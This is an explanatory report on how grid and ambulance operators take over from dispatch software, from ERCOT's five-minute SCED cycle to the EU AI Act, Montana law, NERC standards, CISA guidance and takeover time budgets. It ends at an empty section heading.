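# Human takeover of algorithmic dispatch in critical infrastructure

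## How algorithmic dispatch works and what taking control means

In algorithmic dispatch, software decides which of an infrastructure's resources act, when and how much, and sends them instructions. These resources are mostly power plants and batteries in a power grid, and vehicles and crews in an ambulance service. Power grids have the least slack because supply must match demand at every moment. If generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value (60 hertz in North America), and a large enough drop cuts off customers and can damage power plants. Operators in the control room monitor the software around the clock and have the authority to take over from it.

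Much of the documented practice concerns conventional optimisers, which solve equations that engineers have written. A smaller and more recent part concerns machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from past data.

### One five-minute cycle in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the system operator for most of the state. Its region has more than 27 million customers and over 1,460 generating units (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). ERCOT's dispatch algorithm, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), finds the cheapest set of output levels the network can carry.

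A cycle starts with data that the company representing each plant sends to ERCOT: the plant's status, its current output, the highest and lowest output it can sustain, and how fast it can change output. Batteries also report their state of charge, and wind and solar plants report weather readings (ERCOT, *RTC+B Telemetry Changes*, 2024). A program called the Resource Limit Calculator uses these data to calculate the range within which SCED may set each plant's output. Bad data narrow that range. Under the procedure in force in October 2025, if a plant was producing more than its reported upper limit, SCED held it at its current output and the operator asked the company to correct its telemetry (ERCOT, 2025).

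Forecasts of demand and weather come next. ERCOT (2024) had a separate procedure for demand forecast errors that affect the Resource Limit Calculator, and in the manual of December 2025 ERCOT (2025) makes the operator at the Real-Time Desk responsible for responding to forecast errors. One formula in that manual shows how directly a forecast can bear on a decision:

*ramp available in 30 minutes = plants' upper limits − reserve awards − generation requirement − curtailed wind and solar − expected rise in net load*

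Net load is demand minus wind and solar output. When the result drops below −300 MW, the operator arranges the release of Non-Spin, a reserve that can deliver within half an hour. Three hundred megawatts is about 0.35% of ERCOT's record demand of 85,508 MW, so a small error in the forecast can change what the operator does. (ERCOT revised this trigger in May 2026 to take account of the batteries' state of charge.)

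SCED chooses each plant's output *pᵢ* to minimise the total cost Σ *cᵢpᵢ*, where *cᵢ* is the price at which plant *i* offers its power. The outputs must add up to the demand, each must stay within its plant's range, and the resulting flows must stay within the lines' limits. Suppose plant A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour and plant B at $40, each can produce 500 MW, and demand is 600 MW. The cheapest dispatch is 500 MW from A and 100 MW from B. If the line out of plant A can carry only 400 MW, SCED moves 100 MW from A to B, and each megawatt moved adds $20 an hour to the total cost.

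ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) caps the cost SCED can incur to relieve one more megawatt of congestion, at values that the state's utility commission approves. With a cap of $15 in the example above, SCED's solution would be valid under its own rules but leave the line overloaded, so the operator would have to find another remedy.

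ERCOT redesigned this market on 5 December 2025. Until then, it fixed reserves a day ahead and used SCED only for energy. Now, as Drake explains, each SCED run also determines whether a megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve. An operator who replaces SCED today therefore has to allocate both energy and reserves.

Under the procedure that ERCOT (2026) put into effect on 1 July 2026, SCED still runs every five minutes and typically solves within 20 seconds, as it did in October 2025. ERCOT changed which events start an extra run. In October 2025, one such event was a frequency below 59.955 Hz for more than two minutes. Since July 2026, one minute is enough, and a frequency above 60.045 Hz also counts.

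SCED gives each plant a base point, the output level it is to reach. In the 2024 design, ERCOT sends a set point, a moving target that rises or falls to the new base point over four minutes and includes any second-by-second correction for frequency. If a plant at 200 MW has a new base point of 240 MW and the ramp is a straight line, its target after two minutes is 220 MW, or 223 MW if frequency control needs 3 MW more from it. Software flags plants that stray far from their targets. If their output is moving the wrong way, the operator contacts the companies responsible for them, but by then the next SCED run is close.

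### The layers around the cycle

SCED is too slow for a sudden loss of generation. The first response comes from the plants, whose governors raise output when frequency drops, without any instruction from the control room. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the region, allows six seconds for the fall to stop, and frequency must stay at or above 59.3 Hz even after a loss of 2,750 MW. Regulation reserve then works within the five-minute interval. ERCOT's energy management system adjusts the output of participating generators every four seconds as needed, according to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*. ERCOT's control software treats a deviation of 0.1 Hz as an imbalance of 895 MW, so the 0.03 Hz band that operators try to hold corresponds to roughly 270 MW.

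Separate software handles network security. A state estimator reconstructs the condition of the grid from measurements, and contingency analysis calculates which lines would overload if some other element failed. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) lists SCED as one of several techniques for managing such overloads. The others include phase shifters (devices that steer power from one line to another), action plans that engineers prepare in advance, reserves, and constraints that an operator builds by hand. Unit commitment, the scheduling of which plants are switched on, is slower still.

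| Layer | Time scale | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Plant governors | First 6 seconds | None during the event |
| Regulation reserve | Every 4 seconds | Watch how much remains |
| SCED | Every 5 minutes | Check the solution, rerun it, correct its inputs |
| Network security analysis | Minutes; if the software fails, a substitute assessment within 30 minutes of the last solution | Choose and apply a remedy |
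| Unit commitment | Hourly and day-ahead | Order plants to start or stop |

Taking control involves several people. ERCOT (2025) describes a shift supervisor who oversees separate desks for unit commitment, reliability risk, transmission and security, links to neighbouring grids, real-time dispatch and reserves. The Real-Time Desk operator takes over from SCED, but needs the transmission desk to disconnect customers and the unit commitment desk to start another plant.

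### Where machine learning enters

Forecasting is the least conspicuous way for machine learning to enter dispatch. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report led by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, notes that many utilities had run their own machine-learning projects on energy forecasting or equipment maintenance. Many others had not, because such projects need specialists, labelled data and computing power. Errors in a learned forecast can lead a conventional optimiser to send the wrong instructions to power plants, even though the forecast itself issues none. Classing such a system as "not AI" because its last step is ordinary optimisation overlooks the forecast, which is the unreliable part.

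Tools that advise operators on remedial actions are also in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. GridOptions lays out the evidence for and against several possible actions. Some of these researchers work for grid operators, at TenneT and the French company RTE, so they are well placed to know but also have some stake in the claim. For scale, Choi and colleagues count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States alone.

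Controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) are at an earlier stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues take their examples largely from railways, where researchers train groups of these controllers to reschedule and reroute trains in a simulator named Flatland.

Language models are newer in this setting. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) describe how RTE has connected them to its grid simulator. The agents run studies in simulation and do not dispatch anything. A planning agent breaks an engineer's request into steps, the engineer validates the plan, and other agents load a network model, run the calculations and summarise the output. In preliminary tests on standard benchmark grids and on RTE's own full-size networks, an agent completed a multi-step contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet give no success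 rates and leave quantitative benchmarking to later work. They write that several challenges remain before operational deployment, including recovering from errors and verifying results.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that plan and act over many steps in power systems and three other engineering domains. It describes such agents as "increasingly proposed" and finds human oversight of them inadequate in all four. The documented uses of machine learning in live grid operation are thus forecasting and advice. Actual use in 2026 may be wider, since the claim about GridOptions dates from 2025 and other control rooms may have followed.

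### Three roles and the degrees of intervention

An operator who *approves* reviews each proposed action and must consent before it takes effect. RTE's study assistant works this way when the engineer validates the plan. An operator who *supervises* lets the instructions go out automatically and steps in when something looks wrong. SCED normally works this way. ERCOT sends base points every five minutes and expects the operator to check that SCED has solved and that the solution is reasonable. An operator who *runs* the system, as in manual dispatch, chooses the instructions and issues them by telephone or direct entry.

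One shift can involve all three roles, and a single task can combine them. For example, when ERCOT releases Non-Spin to relieve a congested line, the operator picks the constraint and enters the number of megawatts, and software then selects the plants. The phrase "a human in the loop" tells us little unless we know which of these choices the human makes.

Supervision also requires the power to act. ERCOT's operators have authority to act immediately, up to disconnecting customers, without approval from senior staff. In practice they start with much milder steps. After a sudden loss of more than 450 MW, or a frequency deviation of at least 0.1 Hz, ERCOT (2026) has the operator make sure frequency recovers within 15 minutes, by running SCED manually or entering an offset as needed.

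A manual run changes only when SCED runs, and SCED still chooses every plant's output. An offset changes the total that SCED has to dispatch, but SCED still divides it among the plants. A manually created constraint changes what SCED may do in one part of the network. When operators order a particular plant to a specific level, they choose its output in place of the algorithm, and ERCOT requires them to use the ordinary market processes first. Full manual dispatch extends that choice to the whole fleet. The word "takeover" is probably best reserved for direct orders and full manual dispatch, since in the milder interventions the algorithm continues to dispatch plants with different inputs.

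The milder steps also carry risks. An offset stays in force until someone removes it, so ERCOT tells operators to check that it is gone once frequency is stable. Operators must also not commit an offset while SCED is solving or, when frequency is low, enter more megawatts than the plants have room to add.

### What sets off a takeover

Some takeovers begin with *the operator's choice*. The software is running with no reported fault, but the operator judges its results unsuitable, perhaps because frequency keeps drifting despite new base points. The operator can choose when to take over and already knows the reason, but this kind of takeover depends on someone noticing the problem.

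Others begin with *the algorithm's request*. SCED offers only a rudimentary version, a log of the software's progress through its steps, with information and success messages in green, warnings in blue and errors in red. A fuller request depends on an estimate of how far the algorithm's prediction or proposed action can be trusted. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a power grid design by Marot and others in which an AI agent raises an alarm in advance when confidence in its action is low. The algorithm is still working at that point, so it can send a forecast, a list of options or a holding instruction with the alarm, and an earlier alarm gives the operator more time.

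*Failure* comes without such notice. The optimiser stops producing valid solutions or its inputs are corrupt, and some of the information the operator would want may also be missing. If ERCOT's software receives no new SCED solution for 425 seconds, it automatically switches to emergency base points. In the meantime, regulation reserve keeps correcting the frequency as long as the control system behind it still works, which gives the operator time to understand what has happened.

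### Ambulance dispatch as a second setting

In an ambulance service, dispatch means deciding which crew to send to which call. Software can compare the position and equipment of the available vehicles with the location and urgency of the call, predict travel times and recommend a crew. It can also suggest where idle ambulances should wait. A dispatcher who confirms each assignment is in the approving role; if the software assigns crews by itself, the dispatcher supervises. The same three triggers apply here, but no automatic layer keeps a patient stable while the dispatcher works out what the software has done. The decisions do come one at a time, though, and the crews are people who can answer the radio and report a closed road.

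## What laws, reliability standards and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of AI systems to let people override and stop them, but only if the systems count as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers software that dispatches ambulances and other emergency responders or decides which call comes first. The list does not mention the dispatch of power plants, so the status of that software depends on whether it is a "safety component".

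### When infrastructure software is high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding consultation text, set two conditions for a system to be covered. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting, preventing or limiting events that would injure people or damage property. Its user must also be a company that a member state has designated as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. Two district heating companies could therefore have different duties for the same software if the government has designated only one of them.

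A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) cannot make a high-risk system low-risk by adding an operator who approves its output, because the risk class depends on the system's intended use. Human involvement affects the class only when the provider claims an exemption under Article 6(3), for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that people make.

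The draft gives these examples, among others:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; forecasting imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals; warning the control centre of a likely outage |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights accordingly | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
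| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |

Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. A system that predicts sewage overflow is high-risk, but one that predicts power outages is not. Anomaly detection in electricity grids is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and the output only "enriches" the decision. Human involvement is supposed to make no difference to the classification, so it is unclear what separates these two cases.

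The forecasting examples matter most for dispatch. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could cause "suboptimal dispatch" and affect grid stability, but it excludes such forecasts because it sees no direct link to potential harm. On this reading, most forecasting tools fall outside the Act's strictest rules, and an advisory tool like GridOptions probably does too.

### Is a dispatch optimiser covered?

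A dispatch optimiser does not clearly fall under the high-risk rules, and a conventional one probably falls outside the Act altogether. The Act defines an AI system by its capacity to infer from its input how to produce an output. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude systems for improving or speeding up traditional mathematical optimisation. A European counterpart of SCED seems to fit that exclusion.

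An optimiser that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to classify. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, supports this exclusion. According to its recital 7 (a recital explains a law's purpose but is not itself a rule), a system has a safety function only if the provider's declared purpose for it is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify.

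The argument for including a learned optimiser depends on the word "solely", because security-constrained dispatch also protects the lines. In the two-plant example above, it accepts a higher cost only to avoid overloading a line. A learned dispatcher that sends base points directly to power plants is also more like the traffic-light controller, which is high-risk, than the traffic analysis tool, which changes nothing by itself.

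A component may also qualify as a safety component because of the harm its failure could cause. The original definition covered components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte argues in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough. Recital 7 explains the safety function at length but does not discuss this possibility. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendment, so the final guidelines will have to take the new definition into account.

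The European Commission also wants classification to take account of any backup system that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. Protective relays, which automatically disconnect overloaded lines, would probably count. The duty to provide an override is therefore less likely to apply to a grid with good independent protection. That makes sense for physical damage but much less for blackouts, because a relay protects a line by cutting off its power.

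A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting its software into parts, because the Commission treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, including agents that act in sequence. A learned forecast that is exempt on its own could therefore become part of a high-risk system if it feeds a learned optimiser with a safety purpose.

A learned optimiser that is used only to find cheaper base points, and is backed by independent protection, is probably outside the high-risk class. One that the control room relies on to prevent overloads could reasonably be placed inside it. A company buying such a system today would be prudent to ask for the override functions anyway, because they are difficult to add once the control room's procedures depend on the software.

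### What the Act demands of a high-risk system

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, in proportion to its risks and its degree of autonomy. In a control room, the operators responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
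- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is difficult to apply to dispatch. A machine tool is usually safe once it has stopped moving, but demand for electricity keeps changing after the dispatch software stops. If the plants hold their last base points while demand rises by 40 MW a minute, 400 MW of regulation reserve runs out in ten minutes. The "safe state" of a dispatch system therefore has to include a prepared fallback, and a stop button alone would not satisfy the purpose of the article.

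On automation bias, the Act requires only that operators be in a position to remain aware of the tendency. It does not prescribe an interface, a staffing level or a test of whether they catch errors. A training slide and a screen that makes operators check the evidence before accepting a proposal might both comply, although they are unlikely to work equally well.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. For a wind forecast, that might be an average error and a note that errors grow during storms. This information helps a company write its procedures, but it does not alert an operator when the current forecast is likely to be inaccurate. The Act's closest equivalent to a live warning is Article 14's requirement that operators be able to notice anomalies, and the provider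 decides how to meet it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a level of accuracy and robustness appropriate to its purpose, to perform consistently throughout its life, and to withstand errors and faults as far as possible. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not make them compulsory. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before they put it on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. These tests cover the product, and the Act does not require control rooms to rehearse switching it off and dispatching by hand.

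Article 26 sets out the duties of the grid company as the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The company must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The requirement to give overseers authority fits existing practice at ERCOT.

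None of these articles sets a time within which a person must be able to take over. The Act's only short deadline for infrastructure is in Article 73, which requires incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure to be reported within two days.

These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new Article 113 postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among those uses. The European Union gave delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for revising the Act.

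The delay could last longer for systems that companies install before the new date. According to the law firm COBALT, the requirements will apply to these systems only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the law does not define "substantial". The missing definition matters particularly for machine learning, because a company may retrain a forecasting model every few months without considering it a design change. A dispatch system that starts operating in November 2027 might run for years without having to comply with Article 14.

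### Montana's shutdown requirement and what became of it

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, would have addressed takeover more directly. It covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The company using the system would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider, as appropriate, what disruption a full shutdown might cause. It would also have had to adopt, annually review and test a risk management policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI.

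The bill did not say how long a reasonable time is. For a water reservoir, it could be hours. For a grid on a five-minute dispatch cycle, it might be less than one cycle, or much longer if the plants can safely follow a prepared schedule. A company would have had to work out the figure itself and defend it later, but it would have learned how long the changeover takes from the testing the bill required.

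Legislators removed all of this before the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) passed, and its title now refers to "a risk management policy" instead of "shutdown capabilities". The rule is now section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). It requires the company to develop a reasonable policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The section also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

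The company has to develop the policy "after deploying the system", although the decisions that matter most for a takeover, such as which controls the operator gets and which older software stays available, come earlier. A plan that the company has prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the section does not require that plan to cover AI, so a utility with federal emergency plans might argue that it has nothing more to do.

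The Montana Legislature's definitions further limit the law to machine learning systems, so it does not cover conventional optimisers. The system must also make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. The exclusions largely match the EU's exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. They also cover software that gives information or recommendations in natural language under a policy against unlawful content, so a language model that advises operators would probably be exempt. The act provides no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it.

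The act is mainly a law against government restrictions on computing, which helps explain the retreat. The shutdown requirement was an exception to that approach. The introduced version listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control among the compelling public interests that can justify a restriction. The final version instead lists the facility's development of a risk management policy.

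### Reliability standards on bad data and failed alarms

The grid's rules are older and contain nothing specific to AI, but they come closer to requiring that operators be warned. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Two of them, in effect since 2018, cover the quality of the information operators see on their screens. TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators, which run the lines in an area, and to balancing authorities, which match supply with demand. IRO-018-1(i) contains similar rules for reliability coordinators, which oversee a wider region.

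The first set of requirements says each company needs a procedure for checking the quality of its real-time data. The procedure must include criteria for judging quality, a way to show that quality to the operator, and steps for resolving problems with whoever supplies the data. A measurement may be suspect because it is outside a plausible range, has not changed for too long, or was entered by hand. A coloured flag beside the number is enough to show the operator that it is suspect.

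Transmission operators and reliability coordinators need a similar procedure for the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, including the software that performs it. These assessments evaluate whether the grid is secure now and would remain so if a line or plant failed. Separate standards require operators and coordinators to ensure that one takes place at least every 30 minutes. A conventional program shows signs of trouble when it fails to converge on a solution or its solution does not match the measurements.

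The requirement applies whatever the technique, so it would also cover a neural network that replaced part of the calculation. A neural network produces an answer for almost any input, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing. The company would need another criterion, such as how closely the network's recent answers agree with a full calculation.

Finally, companies must now have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. During the blackout of August 2003, operators in Ohio did not know that their alarm software had stopped working. In its explanatory notes, NERC suggests a "heartbeat" or "watchdog", a small program that checks for a regular signal from the alarm processor and reacts when the signal stops. The monitor should be independent enough to keep running if the alarm processor stalls.

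These standards leave a considerable gap for algorithmic dispatch. They cover real-time data, and NERC uses "real-time" to mean the present as opposed to the future, so a forecast of demand in half an hour doesn't count, even if dispatch depends on it. The analysis requirement applies to security assessments, not to the economic optimiser. In Texas, a forecast that underestimates the rise in net load could keep the operator from releasing reserves in time, yet neither standard requires anyone to indicate that the forecast was doubtful.

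The standards also let each company set its own thresholds for poor data. An auditor can check that the company has criteria and follows them, but a company with lax criteria could comply while its operators see few warnings. This flexibility is practical because voltage readings and wind measurements become stale at different speeds. The same approach could extend fairly easily to forecasts. A company would define what counts as an unreliable forecast, show forecast quality on the screen, and prepare a response to unreliable forecasts.

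### Guidance from nine agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work on the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but companies may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

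This guidance is the most concrete of the texts on takeover. It recommends that companies set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below a level of performance or safety. It also recommends that each process using AI have a failsafe that reverts to "traditional automation or manual". Reverting to traditional automation spares operators the much harder job of dispatching the whole fleet by telephone. A control room whose learned forecast fails can switch to an older statistical forecast and keep SCED running, and one whose learned optimiser fails can return to a conventional optimiser. Montana's original bill, by contrast, mentioned only human control.

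Bypassing the AI also has to be technically possible. CISA advises companies to specify in vendor contracts the conditions under which they can disable AI features, and to keep that control with the operator. Vendors increasingly build AI into their equipment, including models that predict grid frequency, and a company has no usable override in an emergency if only the vendor can turn a feature off. Vendors should also disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Companies should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident procedures.

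The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI system does change control settings, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This would allow language models to run studies for engineers, as at RTE, but hardly to issue base points.

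The agencies say companies should know under which conditions the system fails and how many false alarms it produces relative to real events. Companies should also monitor for drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the training data, preferably on the screens operators already use. For testing, the agencies recommend starting on separate infrastructure, moving on to realistic setups with actual hardware, and only then trying the system in production. Staff should keep their manual skills and know what to do when the AI's output is invalid.

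The agencies give no figures for the thresholds and no time within which a fallback must work, so a company could follow every recommendation and still have a fallback that is too slow. The guidance is also voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, neither creates new requirements nor changes existing law. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Engineers therefore have few standards against which to certify a learned dispatch system. The guidance could still become binding indirectly if companies copy its recommendations into their purchase contracts.

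### The requirements side by side

For the EU AI Act, the table assumes that a system is high-risk, which for a dispatch optimiser is uncertain.

| Text | Binding? | Override | Warning of low accuracy | Time limit for takeover | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, including a stop to a safe state | No live warning; expected accuracy in the instructions | None | Yes, before the system goes on the market |
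| Montana Legislature, bill as introduced | No, replaced before passage | Yes | None | "Reasonable amount of time" | Yes, including the fallback |
| Montana Code Annotated, section 2-10-205 | Yes | None | None | None | None |
| NERC standards TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) | Yes | None | Yes for poor real-time data, poor security analysis and failed alarms; none for forecasts | None | None |
| CISA and partner agencies | No, voluntary | Recommended, with a return to older automation or manual operation | Monitoring and thresholds recommended | None | Recommended, first outside production |

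## Deciding what people approve, supervise or can take over in time

None of the laws, standards or guidance above sets a time limit for a takeover, so each system operator has to work out its own. It can do this with a time budget, which compares the time a takeover needs with the time left before harm occurs. The operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide on a remedy and carry it out, and the equipment then needs time to respond. A takeover is possible only if

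*detection + understanding + decision + execution + physical response < time before harm*

The same comparison applies to an operator who only approves recommendations, because the grid keeps changing while the operator checks each one.

### A line that overloads

Suppose a protective relay disconnects a power line after 15 minutes of overload. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to understand the overload and choose a remedy, and 10 to telephone the power plants. The plants need another 5 to change their output. The total is 27 minutes, 12 more than the relay allows, so the warning must come at least 12 minutes before the overload begins.

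These values are assumptions. Researchers have measured human takeover times mostly in driving and aviation, so a control room would have to time its own operators. The least certain value is the 10 minutes for understanding the problem and deciding what to do. If that step takes 5 to 20 minutes, the whole takeover takes 22 to 37 minutes and the necessary warning time is 7 to 22 minutes. A company that plans for 10 minutes will be too late whenever an unusually confusing problem takes longer.

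The company can also shorten the takeover. With a remedy prepared in advance, understanding and deciding might take 3 minutes, which reduces the warning time to 5 minutes. If the operator can also enter the instructions directly in 2 minutes, the total falls to 12 minutes and the operator can wait until the overload occurs. This is a strong argument for spending money on prepared plans and data links before better forecasts.

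A warning about a future overload is a forecast, so an earlier warning is usually less certain. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, report on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. Operators were under less time pressure when they worked further ahead of real time, but the forecasts were less certain. A company that asks for 22 minutes' notice instead of 12 will probably get more false alarms. RTE has run a competition for AI agents that have to raise such warnings in advance.

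### How nuclear regulators test a manual action

After a fire, some nuclear power plants rely on workers outside the main control room to operate valves and switches by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives the agency's staff criteria for judging whether a plant may rely on this manual work. The criteria cover conventional equipment and physical work, but they are more precise than anything in the rules on AI.

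The Commission measures available time from the cue for action, such as an alarm, to the harm that follows if nobody acts. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. Control room operators could easily forget this last check. After ordering a plant to reduce its output, for example, an operator still has to confirm that the flow on the overloaded line has dropped.

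An action is *feasible* if people can complete it within the available time. It is *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows only that an action is feasible, so a single successful drill of manual dispatch does not show that crews can do it reliably.

To establish reliability, the Commission wants extra time beyond what a demonstration takes. The fire may develop faster than the analysts assumed, and workers may meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they react to time pressure, and people need time to recover from their own slips. In the line example, a company might, as an illustration, add a third to the 27 minutes its operators took in a drill. The takeover then needs 36 minutes, and the warning has to come 21 minutes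 ahead. The Commission convened experts in 2004 to estimate margins for fires, but dispatch would need its own estimates.

An older American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8-1994, builds the margin into the plant's design. According to the Commission, designers must use the standard's time intervals for operator actions in their safety evaluations, and real operators should be able to act faster. By this logic, a function that cannot wait for the full interval should be automatic, even if a quick operator could sometimes perform it in time.

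Much of this applies to dispatch. The Commission counts only staff who are free to do the work, and excludes the fire brigade. A control room should likewise not assume that an operator who is busy with an overload can also telephone 20 power plants. The Commission also distinguishes preventive from reactive actions. Workers start a preventive action as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis, but start a reactive one only after working out what has gone wrong. A rule that operators switch to a fallback whenever the optimiser has failed to solve for a set number of minutes is preventive in this sense. It saves most of the time operators would spend understanding the problem and deciding what to do, but it causes some unnecessary takeovers.

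Dispatch is harder to take over than a reactor because manual dispatch has to continue for as long as the algorithm is unavailable, whereas a reactor in hot shutdown is fairly stable. A crew that completes the handover in time may still fall behind an hour later. Dispatch also leaves little time. The Commission expects a simple analysis when several hours are available, but much more rigour when the actions are complex and there are tens of minutes at most, as in many dispatch takeovers. It accepts that a pass-or-fail analysis may not be possible at all in such cases. A company that cannot show that its takeover is reliable should treat this as a reason to automate the fallback or find earlier warnings.

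### Which layers people can run

People cannot run frequency control by hand. Plant governors respond within seconds, and regulation reserve may need 900 new instructions an hour. The operator in the line example is still noticing the alarm after two minutes. People can instead decide beforehand how much reserve to keep available.

An operator can dispatch plants by hand every five minutes, but only coarsely. If each telephone call takes a minute, one operator can reach five plants per cycle, a tiny part of the Texas fleet. One call can cover several units if the same company represents them, but the operator still has to leave most plants on a schedule and adjust the output of a few large ones. This will cost more than SCED's dispatch, and the operator should load the transmission lines less heavily to allow for errors.

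Rerouting power is better suited to human control, provided the operator gets an early warning. Opening or closing a circuit breaker changes the flows almost at once, so the operator no longer has to allow 5 minutes for the plants to respond. If the other steps take as long as before, the operator needs 7 minutes' warning instead of 12. The difficult part is finding a switching action that relieves one line without overloading another.

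| Layer | Can people interrupt it? | Can people run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency control | Only if another automatic control replaces it at once | No |
| Five-minute dispatch | Yes, at any time | Coarsely, with a few plants moved per cycle |
| Rerouting of power | Yes, at any time | Yes, with an early warning or a prepared plan |
| Unit commitment | Yes, at any time | Yes, but plants can take hours to start |

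An operator who can interrupt an algorithm at any time can't necessarily take over running the system at any time. An operator can stop SCED within seconds, but in the earlier example the regulation reserve then runs out after ten minutes. If manual dispatch takes 27 minutes to start, nobody is balancing the grid for the remaining 17. At night, when demand might rise by only 5 MW a minute instead of 40, the same reserve lasts 80 minutes, which gives the same crew plenty of time to start manual dispatch.

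The right moment to interrupt therefore depends on what is wrong. If SCED's base points are merely doubtful, the operator should first prepare for manual dispatch, by assigning staff and choosing which plants to move, and then stop the software. If the base points are making an overload worse, the operator has to stop the software immediately and rely on an automatic fallback until manual dispatch is ready.

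This also limits how much autonomy a company can safely grant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a mode of full AI-based control in which operators direct autonomous functions and ideally never have to intervene in them. But after a fault, people must be able to step in "with the finest granularity of control". Finer control requires operators to issue more instructions, so a company would have to show that its staff can issue them quickly enough.

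### Manual voltage control in the Iberian blackout

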